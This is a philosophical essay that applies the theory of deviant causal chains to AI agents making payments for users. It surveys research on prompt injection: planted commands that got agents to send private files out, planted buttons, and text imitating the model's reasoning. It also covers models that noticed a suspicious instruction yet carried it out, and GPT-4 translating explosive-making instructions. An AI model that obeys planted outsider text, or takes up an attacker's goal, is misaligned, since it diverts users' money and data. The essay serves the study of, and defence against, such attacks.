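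Buckareff asks whose goals guide the process. If surgeons replace damaged brain tissue with a reliable implant, the implant helps the patient make decisions without reducing the patient's agency. Buckareff thinks the same would be true of neuroscientists who had pledged always to help a man achieve his goals, whatever they wanted themselves, though they would share responsibility for his decisions. But if they steered his decision towards an outcome they chose, Buckareff thinks he would no longer be exercising intentional agency.

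This holds even when no human intervenes at the time. Suppose a surgeon implants a device that carries out a patient's intentions when they suit the surgeon. The device is not an agent in the philosophical sense, but Buckareff argues that it still undermines the patient's agency because it carries out the surgeon's intentions by proxy.

Buckareff is arguing against Derk Pereboom, who describes a man called Plum. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason more selfishly, which guarantees that he will decide to commit a murder. Pereboom thinks Plum is still acting, because his thoughts and actions remain connected in the normal ways, but that he is not morally responsible. Buckareff replies that Plum began the process of deciding, but the neuroscientists guided it to its end.

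### Four attempted repairs

Defenders of the causal theory usually add that the mental states must cause the action "in the right way". They have made many proposals about what the right way is, and four of them include most of the main ideas.

Myles Brand requires an immediate link between the mental state and the start of the bodily process it causes. This deals with the climber, whose nervousness came in between. Keil thinks the requirement also excludes many ordinary intentional actions, in which there is a gap but nothing goes wrong. Bishop doubts that the idea makes sense, since there may be no such thing as the very next cause, just as there is no next point on a line. The requirement also doesn't help with the pigs or the sleeping assassin, because in both examples the man's finger moved just as he intended and the deviation came afterwards.

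Other philosophers require events to match the person's plan. This works better for the gunman, whose plan did not include a stampede. It is less useful for the climber, because he might have planned to loosen his grip, and his grip did loosen. It is also unclear how close the match has to be. Keil discusses Carl Ginet's example of a footballer who kicks the ball hard at the goal. The goalkeeper deflects it slightly, but it goes in. The player scored intentionally, although he did not plan the deflection. Almost every action departs from its plan in some detail. Whether events matched the first assassin's plan depends on how he would have put it into words. What happened fits "The victim dies of a gunshot" but not "I shoot the victim".

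A third proposal is that the action must be sensitive to the content of the intention, so that a different intention, or different information about how to fulfil it, would have led to a different movement. The climber fails this test because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, he would have let go in the same way if the rope had been stickier. The first assassin seems to fail too, since the second would have shot the same victim even if the first had been aiming at somebody else.

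Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, defends a version of this proposal, on which a mental state must cause the action in virtue of its content. Nervousness moved the climber's hands, and the content of his desire had no part in that last step. A critic might object that every intention works through nerve signals and muscle contractions, which have no content either. Schlosser answers that these belong to a lower level of explanation. In everyday psychological terms, an intention to raise an arm causes the arm to rise with nothing in between. Nervousness counts as an interruption because it belongs to everyday psychology.

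Sensitivity is probably the most useful of the four, but Peacocke designed his example to defeat it. The neurophysiologist reproduces whatever the patient intends, so a different intention would have led to a different movement.

The fourth proposal, continuing guidance, comes from Harry Frankfurt. He suggested that something counts as an action because of what happens while the person is acting, not because of what happened beforehand. People keep their movements on course as they act, and the climber was no longer doing so. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories and build an account of action on this idea. That may be good advice, but it gives up the causal theorist's aim of explaining guidance in terms of simpler causes. Keil adds that people often can't guide the later stages of an action, since nobody can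 steer a bullet after firing it. Guidance doesn't settle Peacocke's example either, because the dispute there is about which of two people is guiding the arm.

### Doubts about any general answer

Davidson came to think that nobody could complete the definition. In a footnote to the 1963 paper he had looked forward to a full statement of the conditions for intentional action, but ten years later he wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action. He argued that a complete list of conditions would amount to a strict law for deducing how a person will act from their attitudes. He did not believe that such laws exist for mental states, though he still thought that reasons cause actions.

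Keil doubts that neuroscience will find what the definition lacks, because nothing in nature distinguishes normal chains from deviant ones. He compares them to the main effects and side effects of a medicine, which differ only in that people want one and not the other, not in any chemical property. A scientist could look for a physical pattern common to deviant chains only after somebody had identified them by asking what people meant to do. Keil allows that Mele may be right to expect such a pattern in cases like the climber's, where the fault lies in the control of the muscles, but he sees no prospect of one in the case of the pigs.

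Keil's own explanation starts from the fact that plans leave details out. If Flaubert does not say whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her shoulder, there is no fact of the matter. A plan has similar gaps, but they are filled by what actually happens when someone carries it out. The gunman had never thought about pigs, so his plan neither included them nor ruled them out. Only afterwards could he say that he did not mean it to happen like that. For Keil, a causal chain is deviant when it departs from the course of events that would have fitted the intention as the person specifies it afterwards.

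This seems to let people rewrite their intentions once they have seen the result. To prevent that, Keil adopts Christoph Lumer's test of whether the person would have gone ahead in the same way if they had known about the complication beforehand. The footballer would have taken the same shot, so the deflection makes no difference. Keil thinks the person's state of mind at the time determines the answer, even though nobody asked the question then. The test is less reliable for people who care only about the result, since a sufficiently ruthless gunman might have fired even if he had known about the pigs.

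Tännsjö (2009), in *On deviant causal chains*, concludes that philosophers do not need a general criterion, because each type of action has its own standards. A climber must control his hand movements to let go of a rope intentionally, but someone who kicks a ball makes many leg movements that do not respond to any wish to move in exactly that way. Schlosser, whose proposal Tännsjö criticised, replied that these leg movements are parts of the kick. Part of an action cannot cause that action, so the movements are not an example of an intention causing an action through something that lacks content. Schlosser also objected that Tännsjö never states the separate standards and says only that people have a feel for the difference between kicking a ball and bending it like David Beckham.

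Schlosser's reply deals with the example, but it does not prove that a general criterion exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that philosophers have not agreed on one. Paul says much the same, and argues that the main rival theory, which explains intentional action by the agent's own knowledge of what she is doing, has its own deviance problem. Philosophers agree much more about the examples than about the theories. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that the climber let go intentionally, even though they disagree about why. It is therefore safer to compare a new case with several of these examples than to rely on any one repair.

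### From a person's body to an agent's tool calls

Most of this debate is about people moving their own bodies. Applying it to a payment that an AI agent makes for a user extends the philosophy, and Davidson, Peacocke and Bishop did not draw the conclusions that follow. Buckareff's remarks about pledged helpers and programmed devices come closest to the AI case, but he too is discussing interference with a human brain.

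In a delegated payment, the user's intention leads to a request, and the agent's reading of the request leads to the transfer. Typing the request is the user's own bodily action, and it goes as intended in all six cases. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* draws a similar distinction in cases involving two people. When one person gets another to do something, the first has acted before the second begins, whereas Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes before the patient has acted. So from the user's point of view, any deviance in a delegated payment is strictly nonbasic, as in the pigs example.

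The climber is still a useful comparison. A user who delegates a payment leaves the last steps to the agent, including which account to pay and when. The agent's reading of the request is then the only connection between the user's intention and the payment, much as nerves and muscles connect a person's intention to move with the movement. If something bypasses that reading, the connection is lost. The comparison requires only that the agent's tool calls normally depend on what the user asked for, not that the agent has intentions of its own.

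Peacocke's ban would be far too strict for delegation. Nobody could then intentionally pay a bill through an accountant, since the accountant has intentions too. Buckareff's distinction is more helpful. An agent that works towards whatever its user wants resembles the pledged neuroscientists, while one that follows a stranger's text resembles the device that serves its designer. Buckareff also says that outside interference is especially damaging when the person is not knowingly cooperating with whoever is interfering. The user knowingly cooperates with the agent, but not with a stranger who plants text for it to find.

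Sensitivity can also be tested here, by checking whether the agent would have made a different payment if the user had asked for that one and everything else had stayed the same. Engineers can try this by changing the request and running the agent again, although the result is harder to interpret than it sounds. Passing the test does not prove that the payment was the user's own, because Peacocke's patient would also pass, but failing it is good evidence that the user's intention did not determine what the agent did.

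### The six payments

Case 1 has a normal causal chain. The agent's reading of the request leads to the transfer, and a different request would have led to a different transfer. The user has paid Alice intentionally, with the agent's help.

Case 2 is normal too, even though the agent could not have made the payment without the bank's reply. People who act for themselves also depend on outside information, and a driver who follows road signs to the coast still drives there intentionally. Buckareff's definition of intentional agency allows for this, since he describes a person as guiding an action by responding to the environment. The search also depends on the request, and would have returned Bob's number if the user had asked to pay Bob. Like the assistant who holds the wires, the bank's tool completes the connection without deciding who gets the money.

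In case 6, outside text does determine what the agent does. Suppose the agent found the planted text only because the user had sent it on the errand. The user's intention was then a cause of the payment, and the payment matches it in every detail. But the intention led the agent to text that would have made it pay Alice even if the user had asked it to pay Bob. In much the same way, the climber's desire made him nervous, and the nervousness made him loosen his hold without deciding to. If the two cases are alike, the payment to Alice did not carry out the user's intention, even though the user wanted her to be paid.

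The likeness is limited because nervousness has no purpose, whereas the stranger wanted Alice to get the money. The user is therefore also like the first assassin, who set off somebody else's plan for the same result. If the agent would have found and obeyed the text even without the user's request, the user's intention did not cause the payment, and the match between the two is a coincidence rather than a deviant chain.

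The fact that the agent would have paid Alice anyway does not change the verdict in Case 6, because the stranger's order caused the payment and the user's request was only a backup. Davidson's discussion of free will includes the reverse case, in which someone chooses to do what outside forces would otherwise have made them do. He held that the action is still intentional, because the person's own attitudes caused it. The verdict on Case 6 would change if the agent had compared the text with the request and would have ignored any difference that favoured the stranger. The user's request would then still have controlled who got paid, and the text would have been little more than a reminder.

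Lumer's test gives more support for treating the payment in case 6 as intended. If somebody had warned the user that a stranger's text would trigger it, the user might have gone ahead anyway, since Alice would get her money. Keil would distrust this indifference to how the payment came about. He thinks people who accept any route to their goal after the event are covering up the fact that they did not intend what happened.

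In case 3 the errand fails. Mallory gets the money, so there is no intended result that a deviant chain could have produced. The user's request did help cause the payment, because it set the agent to work and so led it to the planted text. But it contributed in the same way that the first assassin's shot contributed to the killing, and that does not make the payment the user's own.

The errand also fails in case 4, but at a later point. The agent reads the request correctly and decides to pay Alice, and then the forged number sends the money to Mallory. The case belongs with the gunman rather than the climber because the chain goes astray after the decision, and what happens is still intended under one description, as a payment to the account on the invoice. It falls short of a true deviant chain only because Alice is not paid. Suppose the forger had mistyped Mallory's number and happened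 to enter Alice's. Alice would then be paid because of a forgery meant to divert her money, which is as clear an example of nonbasic deviance as the pigs. In both versions, the attempt to pay Alice was the user's own, but the user did not intentionally bring about its outcome.

Case 5 is the most awkward, because the user's words cover the payment to Mallory. The payment is even sensitive to the request in one respect, since the agent would not have made it if the user had not told it to do everything on the list. But the user's plan didn't specify what was on the list, and an outsider added the line about Mallory. Keil's approach gives a clear answer here. A user who had known about the extra line would have crossed it out, so "I didn't mean that" is an honest report of the original intention, not a change of mind. The user intentionally had the list carried out but unintentionally paid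 Mallory, just as Davidson's woman at the switch intentionally turned on the light but unintentionally alerted the prowler.

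## The view that the agent's aim decides

Employers judge an assistant's mistakes partly by what the assistant was trying to do. An assistant who pays a forged invoice in good faith makes an error but is still working for the employer, while one who knowingly sends the same sum to the forger is not, at least for that payment. If AI agents can try to do things in a similar sense, a hijacked agent may still be acting for its principal, depending on what it is trying to do.

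### Intent alignment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment". His definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned system can still misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or have false beliefs. Correcting these faults would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

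Christiano gives the example of an AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The AI's aim can be described as "to do what the operator wants" or as "to buy apples". Christiano counts the AI as aligned despite its mistake, because it buys the apples in order to do what the operator wants.

The agent in case 4 is in much the same position. It is trying to pay Alice because the user asked it to, but it has a false belief about her account number. By Christiano's definition, it is still working for the user when it sends the money to Mallory. An agent that has adopted the outsider's goal is no longer working for the user, even if it makes the same transfer.

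In case 3, the agent may pay Mallory because it takes the planted text for the user's own words. If so, it is trying to do what the user wants but is wrong about what that is, so it counts as aligned. This result is awkward because the attacker was hoping for that misreading. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) similarly describe a hijacked agent as confused about what its principal intended, and they blame the way developers design agents to trust outside content, not misaligned models.

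Christiano also expects an aligned system to find out what its operator wants, and to decide whether to ask by considering how much depends on the answer, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. A careful assistant would surely ask about a sudden switch from Alice to Mallory. An agent that doesn't ask may just have misjudged when to, which Christiano allows an aligned system to do. But it may never have been trying to do what the user wants. Perhaps it follows anything that reads like an order, which looks like loyalty as long as only the user gives orders.

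### What it means to intend an outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that does not require reading the agent's mind. Suppose an agent takes action a, which causes outcome o. Roughly, the agent intended o if another action a′ would become just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause o.

The idea is that people lose interest in an action once they are sure of getting what they wanted from it. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy someone else's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still burn it down if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

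The formal version uses a causal model of the situation as the agent believes it to be. The agent follows a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, and could have followed another policy π̂. Let U be the total value of the result to the agent, and let Y be a set of outcomes. Simplifying the notation, the agent intends the outcomes in Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

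and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the condition. E stands for the expected value. Ward and colleagues also limit the guarantee to the circumstances in which the agent brings the outcome about, which excludes lucky accidents.

Because the model contains the agent's beliefs, an agent can cause something it wants without intending to. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with Louis, who plans to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, he becomes so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The case closely resembles that of Davidson's climber. In Louis's model of the situation, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

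### Three agents with invented payoffs

This example uses invented numbers to apply the definition to cases 3 and 4. Each agent below gains 10 points if it expects to achieve what it ultimately wants, and loses 1 point for the effort of making a transfer. All three agents send the money to Mallory, and their only alternative is to do nothing.

| Agent (all payoffs invented) | Makes the transfer | Does nothing | Does nothing, but Mallory is sure to get the money | Does nothing, but the user's wishes are sure to come true |
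|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 3: wants what the outsider wants | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Case 3: thinks the user wrote the planted text | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Case 4: believes the forged invoice | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent intends an outcome if, with that outcome guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth at least the 9 points it expects from the transfer. The first agent intends Mallory to get the money and has no interest in the user's wishes. The agent in case 4 intends the user's wishes to be fulfilled, which it thinks means Alice gets paid. It intends the money to reach the account on the invoice because it believes the account is Alice's. It does not intend to pay Mallory, because in its model she has nothing to do with the payment.

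The mistaken agent in the second row intends both outcomes, because it wants to satisfy the user and believes that paying Mallory is the way to do it. Ward and colleagues count necessary steps towards a goal as intended, such as a coffee robot's purchase of the beans. Distinguishing an agent that has changed sides from one that misread a message therefore requires knowing why it wanted Mallory to have the money, not just whether it intended to pay her.

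Nobody can look up a real model's payoffs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition, in which an observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent then behaves differently. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, whatever the observer changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

Ward and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4, a 2023 model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

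A similar test might separate the two agents in case 3. If somebody convinced them that the user had not written the planted text, the mistaken agent should go back to paying Alice, while the other should still try to pay Mallory. Telling them that Mallory already has her money would not separate them, because both would stop.

A test like this can change an agent's aims as well as its beliefs. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly,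 an agent told that a stranger wrote the text might stop because developers have trained it to resist prompt injection, which would not reveal what it had been trying to do before.

### Whose words the model takes them for

Researchers have also looked inside hijacked models. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models keep track of where text comes from. Developers mark each part of a model's context with a role, such as user, tool result or the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues put the same passages of web text inside the markers for five roles. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell which markers surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

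The researchers then took real user messages from 200 chatbot conversations and labeled them as tool results. If the models had relied on the labels, the probes should have classified the messages as tool results. In four models, the probes instead gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the text was the user's, so the way the text was written mattered more than the label.

This confusion also predicted hijacking. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages containing a planted command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same in 1,000 attempts but varied the text around it. Before the model wrote anything, they used probes to measure how strongly it represented the command as the user's. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 70 percent in the highest-scoring group.

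These results support the idea that hijacked agents are often wrong about who wrote a command, but they do not prove it. In training, text in the user's role is both written by the user and meant to be obeyed. A high score might therefore mean that the model represents the command as the user's words, or only as the kind of text it follows. The first would be an honest mistake about what the user wants, while the second would fit an agent that obeys orders from anyone. Ye and colleagues also tested only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest models.

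In another experiment, the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning. Agents then sent the private file in 56 to 70 percent of attempts, whereas the ordinary planted command succeeded at most 2 percent of the time with every model but one. In related tests on chatbots, absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones. The model seems to have treated a stranger's conclusion as its own, which is hard to describe as a misunderstanding of the user.

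### What hijacked models write before they act

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on copies of popular websites in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 planted messages and counted a run as a hijacking if the agent clicked the planted button or link. On average, agents were hijacked in 25 percent of runs, ranging from 13 percent for GPT-5 to 43 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

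They also published a selection of the models' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was collecting negative restaurant reviews, thought a fake policy notice was blocking the page and clicked it "to proceed and access the full reviews". DeepSeek-R1 decided that a planted button would reveal the rest of an email it needed to read. Neither model wrote that the user had given a new order, and both treated the click as a step in their existing task. They therefore resemble the agent with the forged invoice more than one that has started working for the attacker.

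GPT-5 clicked in one run without giving any reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a planted message in one run of a task and rejected it in another. Korgul and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common each kind of reasoning is.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction. On attacks, tasks and standing instructions that the probes had not seen in training, the best probe for each of eight models scored between 0.934 and 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So information that the tool result contained a planted instruction was usually present inside the model.

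They then took 634 turns in which a probe had correctly detected a planted instruction in the context of Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, and had another model classify its reasoning and its next action:

| What Qwen3-8B did | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not consider the risk in its reasoning | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk but did not respond effectively | 298 | 47.0% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

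The middle row is the hardest to explain as an honest mistake, because a model that writes that an instruction looks suspicious and then helps carry it out has not simply taken it for the user's. But these are single turns rather than completed hijackings, and they come from test settings where attacks on this model were especially likely to succeed. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how it decides.

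The two sets of probe results could both be right, although one suggests that models represent planted commands as the user's and the other suggests that models detect that something has been planted. An order in the user's style is unusual inside a tool result, and a model could represent that combination while still treating the order as one to follow. Dong and colleagues compared the Qwen3-8B probe with statements the model might accept about its situation, and the best match was that a tool result contained a directive about how to respond.

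A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels mark whether the model was exposed to an attack, not whether it noticed the attack or gave in to it. They got more direct evidence by inserting a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe detected an attack. In a set of difficult tests, the share of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2 to 2.9 percent. The warning would probably not have worked so well if the model had firmly adopted the attackers' goals. Still, it could have changed what the model was trying to do rather than brought out an aim the model already had.

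*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) analysed 2,087 successful hijackings and found that agents often went back to the user's task afterwards. They did so in 67.70 percent of cases where the final answer did not mention the planted task. When the answer did mention it, 70.92 percent of runs ended with the planted task. Returning to the user's task does not prove that an agent is still acting for the user, since an employee who steals may also finish the day's work. But it suggests that the planted task often adds to the user's goal rather than replacing it.

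### Whether models have intentions at all

Murray Shanahan warns against describing language models with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends", which may suggest a human mind where there is none. Ward and colleagues cite this warning and reply that a behavioural definition gives these words a testable meaning. Under such a definition, saying that an agent intends an outcome means predicting how it would act if the outcome were guaranteed. This makes no claim about consciousness or inner experience.

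This reply implies that very simple systems can have intentions too. A thermostat turns off the heating if the room gets warm in some other way, so it behaves as if it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may cover a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate to describe a system as having intentions the better it fits the model of a rational agent. A hijacked AI agent may fit that model badly. If it accepts a planted message in one run and rejects the same message in the next, it may have no stable aim for a test to discover.

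Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a different behavioural measure, for investigating accidents such as a self-driving car's collision with a pedestrian. Let P be the probability that the agent's policy leads to the event, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy would give. The measure is

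ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

If the difference between P_max and P_min is large, a value near 1 is evidence that the agent acted to bring the event about. If the difference is small, the agent had little influence on the event, so its behaviour is weak evidence of its aim.

This measure avoids claims about minds, but it could lead an investigator to wrongly accuse the agent in case 4. Given the forged invoice, the agent's way of working makes it almost certain that Mallory gets the money, so ρ is close to 1. The investigator would have to repeat the calculation with a genuine invoice to see that the same agent pays Alice. Cano Córdoba and colleagues do compare similar scenarios, but only when the first result is inconclusive. Behavioural measures also need to account for the information the agent had.

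### Good aims and lost money

A well-meaning agent can still empty someone's account. In case 4 the user loses as much as if the agent had joined the forger, and someone who only wants to protect the money has little reason to care which happened. Christiano's definition allows for this, because he deliberately separates motive from competence. The distinction matters when choosing a fix. Checking account numbers with the bank would help an agent that is trying to pay Alice, but not one that wants Mallory to have the money, and making the second agent more capable would make it more dangerous.

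The line between being wrong about what the user wants and pursuing something else is less clear than this suggests, and critics of the definition have asked where it falls. An agent that believed every web page spoke for its user could count as perfectly aligned while doing whatever strangers told it. Another objection is that the definition makes resisting manipulation a matter of competence, which may make it look less urgent than it is. Christiano has since agreed that a definition should not decide which problems matter most, but he still thinks it is useful to discuss motives separately.

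### The six payments judged by the agent's aim

Cases 1 and 2 are straightforward if the agent is trying to do what the user asked. Looking up Alice's number is part of that attempt, and it doesn't matter that the number came from the bank.

The verdict in Case 3 depends on what the agent is trying to do. If it has taken up the outsider's goal, or knows that a stranger wrote the text and obeys anyway, it is not acting for the user. If it believes that the user has changed the payee, it is still trying to serve the user, although the user never wanted this payment. Studies of hijacked models suggest that both kinds of failure occur, along with many in which the model never considers who wrote the instruction.

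In case 4 the agent acts for the user throughout. Judging by aim differs most clearly here from judging by authority, which treats the forged invoice and the planted command alike. The user can fairly call the agent careless, but not disloyal.

The agent in case 5 is usually trying to do what the user wants too. The user told it to do everything on the list, so it has good reason to think the user wants Mallory paid. The verdict would be different if the agent had noticed that somebody else added the line and had still paid her without asking the user.

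In case 6 the agent intends Alice to get the money whether it is working for the user or the stranger, so the payment doesn't show which of them it was working for. It was acting for the user if it took the planted text for a repetition of the user's request. If it paid her because it had started working for the stranger, it was no longer acting for the user, who got the intended result only because the stranger happened to want the same thing.

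## The view that source and purpose decide

The same instruction to delete a file may be routine when it comes from the file's owner and an attack when it comes from a stranger. In March 2026, Vincent Siu and colleagues used a similar example in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* to argue that an action's safety always depends on who asked for it and what task it was meant to serve.

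Their work is about security, but it suggests another way to decide whose intention an action carries out. On this view, an action is the principal's own if the instruction came from someone entitled to give it and the action serves the task that person set. We can apply this test without looking inside the model to find out what it was trying to do. Permission alone is not enough, because an agent may have access to its user's medical records, but reading them is not part of its task if the user only asked for recipes.

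### Four conditions for a secure action

Siu and colleagues begin with the execution context, which is everything that bears on whether an action at step t is authorized. In slightly simplified notation, it is

Cₜ = (p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ, Eₜ, Sₜ, G)

Here p is the user's request, Tr is the sequence of actions and results so far, M is the memory the agent keeps between tasks, and E is the state of outside systems, such as the balance of a bank account. A source is anything that produces information, including a user, a tool, a website or the agent itself. Sₜ is the set of authenticated sources, and the graph G records which sources may access or influence which others.

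Two identical transfers to Mallory can therefore have different contexts. If the user typed her name, it is in p. If an outsider planted it on a web page, it is in Tr, and the outsider is not in Sₜ.

An action is secure in a given context if it meets four conditions. Siu and colleagues illustrate them with an assistant that suggests recipes and orders ingredients:

| Condition | What it requires | How the cooking assistant could break it |
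|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The task is one the agent may pursue, and its steps so far fit that task | It starts shopping for a new pan because the recipe recommends one |
| Action alignment | The next action serves the task | It turns on a microphone in case people mention ingredients |
| Source authorization | The instructions it follows come from authenticated sources | It pays with a card that the recipe website told it to use |
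| Data isolation | Information goes only where its sources are allowed to send it | It tells one user about another user's grocery budget |

The pan and the card show why source and purpose need separate checks. The assistant expanded its own task by shopping for a pan, so a check on sources would find no outside instruction and miss the problem. Paying with the card does get the groceries bought, so a check on purpose would miss that the user never let a website determine how to pay.

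Siu and colleagues analysed 87 papers and matched the attacks in them to breaches of one or more conditions, but they do not claim that the list is complete. Their framework also assumes one agent working for one user, so it does not cover what happens to a user's authorization when one agent passes a task to another.

### What a perfect check would need

To check the four conditions, somebody would have to know things that no log records. Siu and colleagues represent this knowledge as five "oracle functions":

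- I identifies which inputs the agent followed as instructions.
- L traces each input to its sources.
- Hₚ works out the task, o₀, from the user's request.
- H_Tr judges whether the steps so far serve that task.
- Hₐ judges whether the next action serves it, returning 1 for yes and 0 for no.

With perfect versions of these functions, case 3 would be easy. Function I would pick out the planted text, L would trace it to an outsider, Hₚ would identify the task as paying Alice, and Hₐ would return 0 for a transfer to Mallory.

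These functions are ideals that developers can only approximate. Siu and colleagues compare them to the ideal components that cryptographers define to judge real protocols. Developers can ask a second language model whether an action fits the task, but its answers may be inconsistent, and an attacker can try to manipulate it too. They can also ask the agent which instruction it followed, but its answer may be a justification generated afterwards. Siu and colleagues regard instruction attribution, which the function I performs, as an open problem.

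Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an instruction. Siu and colleagues treat an input as an instruction if it caused an action. Taken literally, this definition makes the bank's reply in case 2 an instruction, because the agent would not have made the transfer without the account number. They acknowledge that influence comes in degrees, but their function must return yes or no.

They also cite results from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, as evidence that checking purpose works better than checking sources. Two defences that they class as purpose checks reduced successful attacks by 86 and 88 percent, while defences that only helped the agent keep track of instructions or sources reduced them by at most 28 percent. But one of the two purpose checks was a detector of planted prompts, and elsewhere in the paper they treat scanning inputs for instructions as an attempt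 to check sources. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0 to 41.5 percent. These figures are therefore weak evidence on whether source or purpose matters more.

### When a stranger orders what the user wants

Siu and colleagues define an indirect prompt injection more narrowly than most researchers. It occurs when both of these are true:

- At least one source of the instructions that the agent followed is not in Sₜ.
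- Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 0, meaning that action aₜ does not serve the user's task.

Proponents of this view judge whether an instruction is an attack by both its source and its purpose, because people often want agents to follow a stranger's instructions. A user who asks for help with an online recipe wants the oven set to the temperature in the recipe, even though the recipe's author is not an authenticated source. If that instruction counted as an attack, the assistant could not do its job.

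By this definition, case 6 is not a prompt injection. The agent followed a stranger's instruction, but the payment to Alice was what the user had asked for, so Hₐ is 1. If the stranger had named Mallory instead and the agent had obeyed, it would have been an injection.

The definition determines whether there was an attack, but not whether the payment was authorized. The paper gives two answers to that second question. When Siu and colleagues explain source authorization in words, they say that any instruction from an unauthenticated source violates it. They use the card as their example and stress that it is a violation even though the purchase serves the task. Case 6 would be a violation for the same reason.

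Their formula is more lenient. It requires every source s of the agent's instructions to satisfy

s ∈ Sₜ or Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1

The second half allows for the recipe. But action alignment already requires Hₐ to be 1, so any action that meets that requirement also meets the source condition, which therefore never rules anything out. Under the formula, the payment in case 6 is secure, and so is the purchase with the card that the website chose, which contradicts the paper's own example.

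The card differs from the oven temperature because the user left the temperature to the recipe. Siu and colleagues come close to this distinction when they call the card a "specific privileged resource" that only the user should select. A better source condition would let outsiders decide only what the user has left open to them, so the recipe could determine the oven temperature but not which card is used.

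With this change, the payment in case 6 is still authorized, because the user had already decided everything that the planted text specified. The agent was still wrong to follow a stranger's order. Someone who thinks it matters what caused the agent to pay will find this verdict too generous.

### Developers' rules on whose instructions count

Companies that make language models also have to decide whose instructions the models should follow. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in the Model Spec. The first version (OpenAI 2024) ranked instructions by the role of the message that contained them. The application, not the model, sets that role. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the ranking in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*: the platform's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and finally those in tool results.

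Under the 2024 rules, a model was to treat quoted text, attached files and tool results as untrusted data, and any instructions in them as information. For example, if someone emailed a demand for payment by Friday, the agent might find the demand useful to know about but was not obliged to pay. The user could override this default by telling the model, in unquoted text, to follow what a document says.

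Later versions kept the basic structure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that every instruction has an authority level and that the same system covers requests that leave an agent to fill in the details. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the ranking stayed essentially the same in the version of 29 October 2026, but OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk.

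These rules entitle others besides the user to give instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. If a shop's chatbot refuses a customer's request because the shop forbids it, the chatbot has not been hijacked, since the shop outranks the customer.

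The October version also puts more emphasis on purpose. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions to handle situations their instructions do not address. A new section covers how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what someone wants. Outside text can therefore help an agent interpret a request without having authority to change it.

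Mowshowitz welcomes a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. A model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would choose as "a decision the user has already made". So when a request is ambiguous, the model should neither apply the words mechanically nor act on its own guess about what the user really wants.

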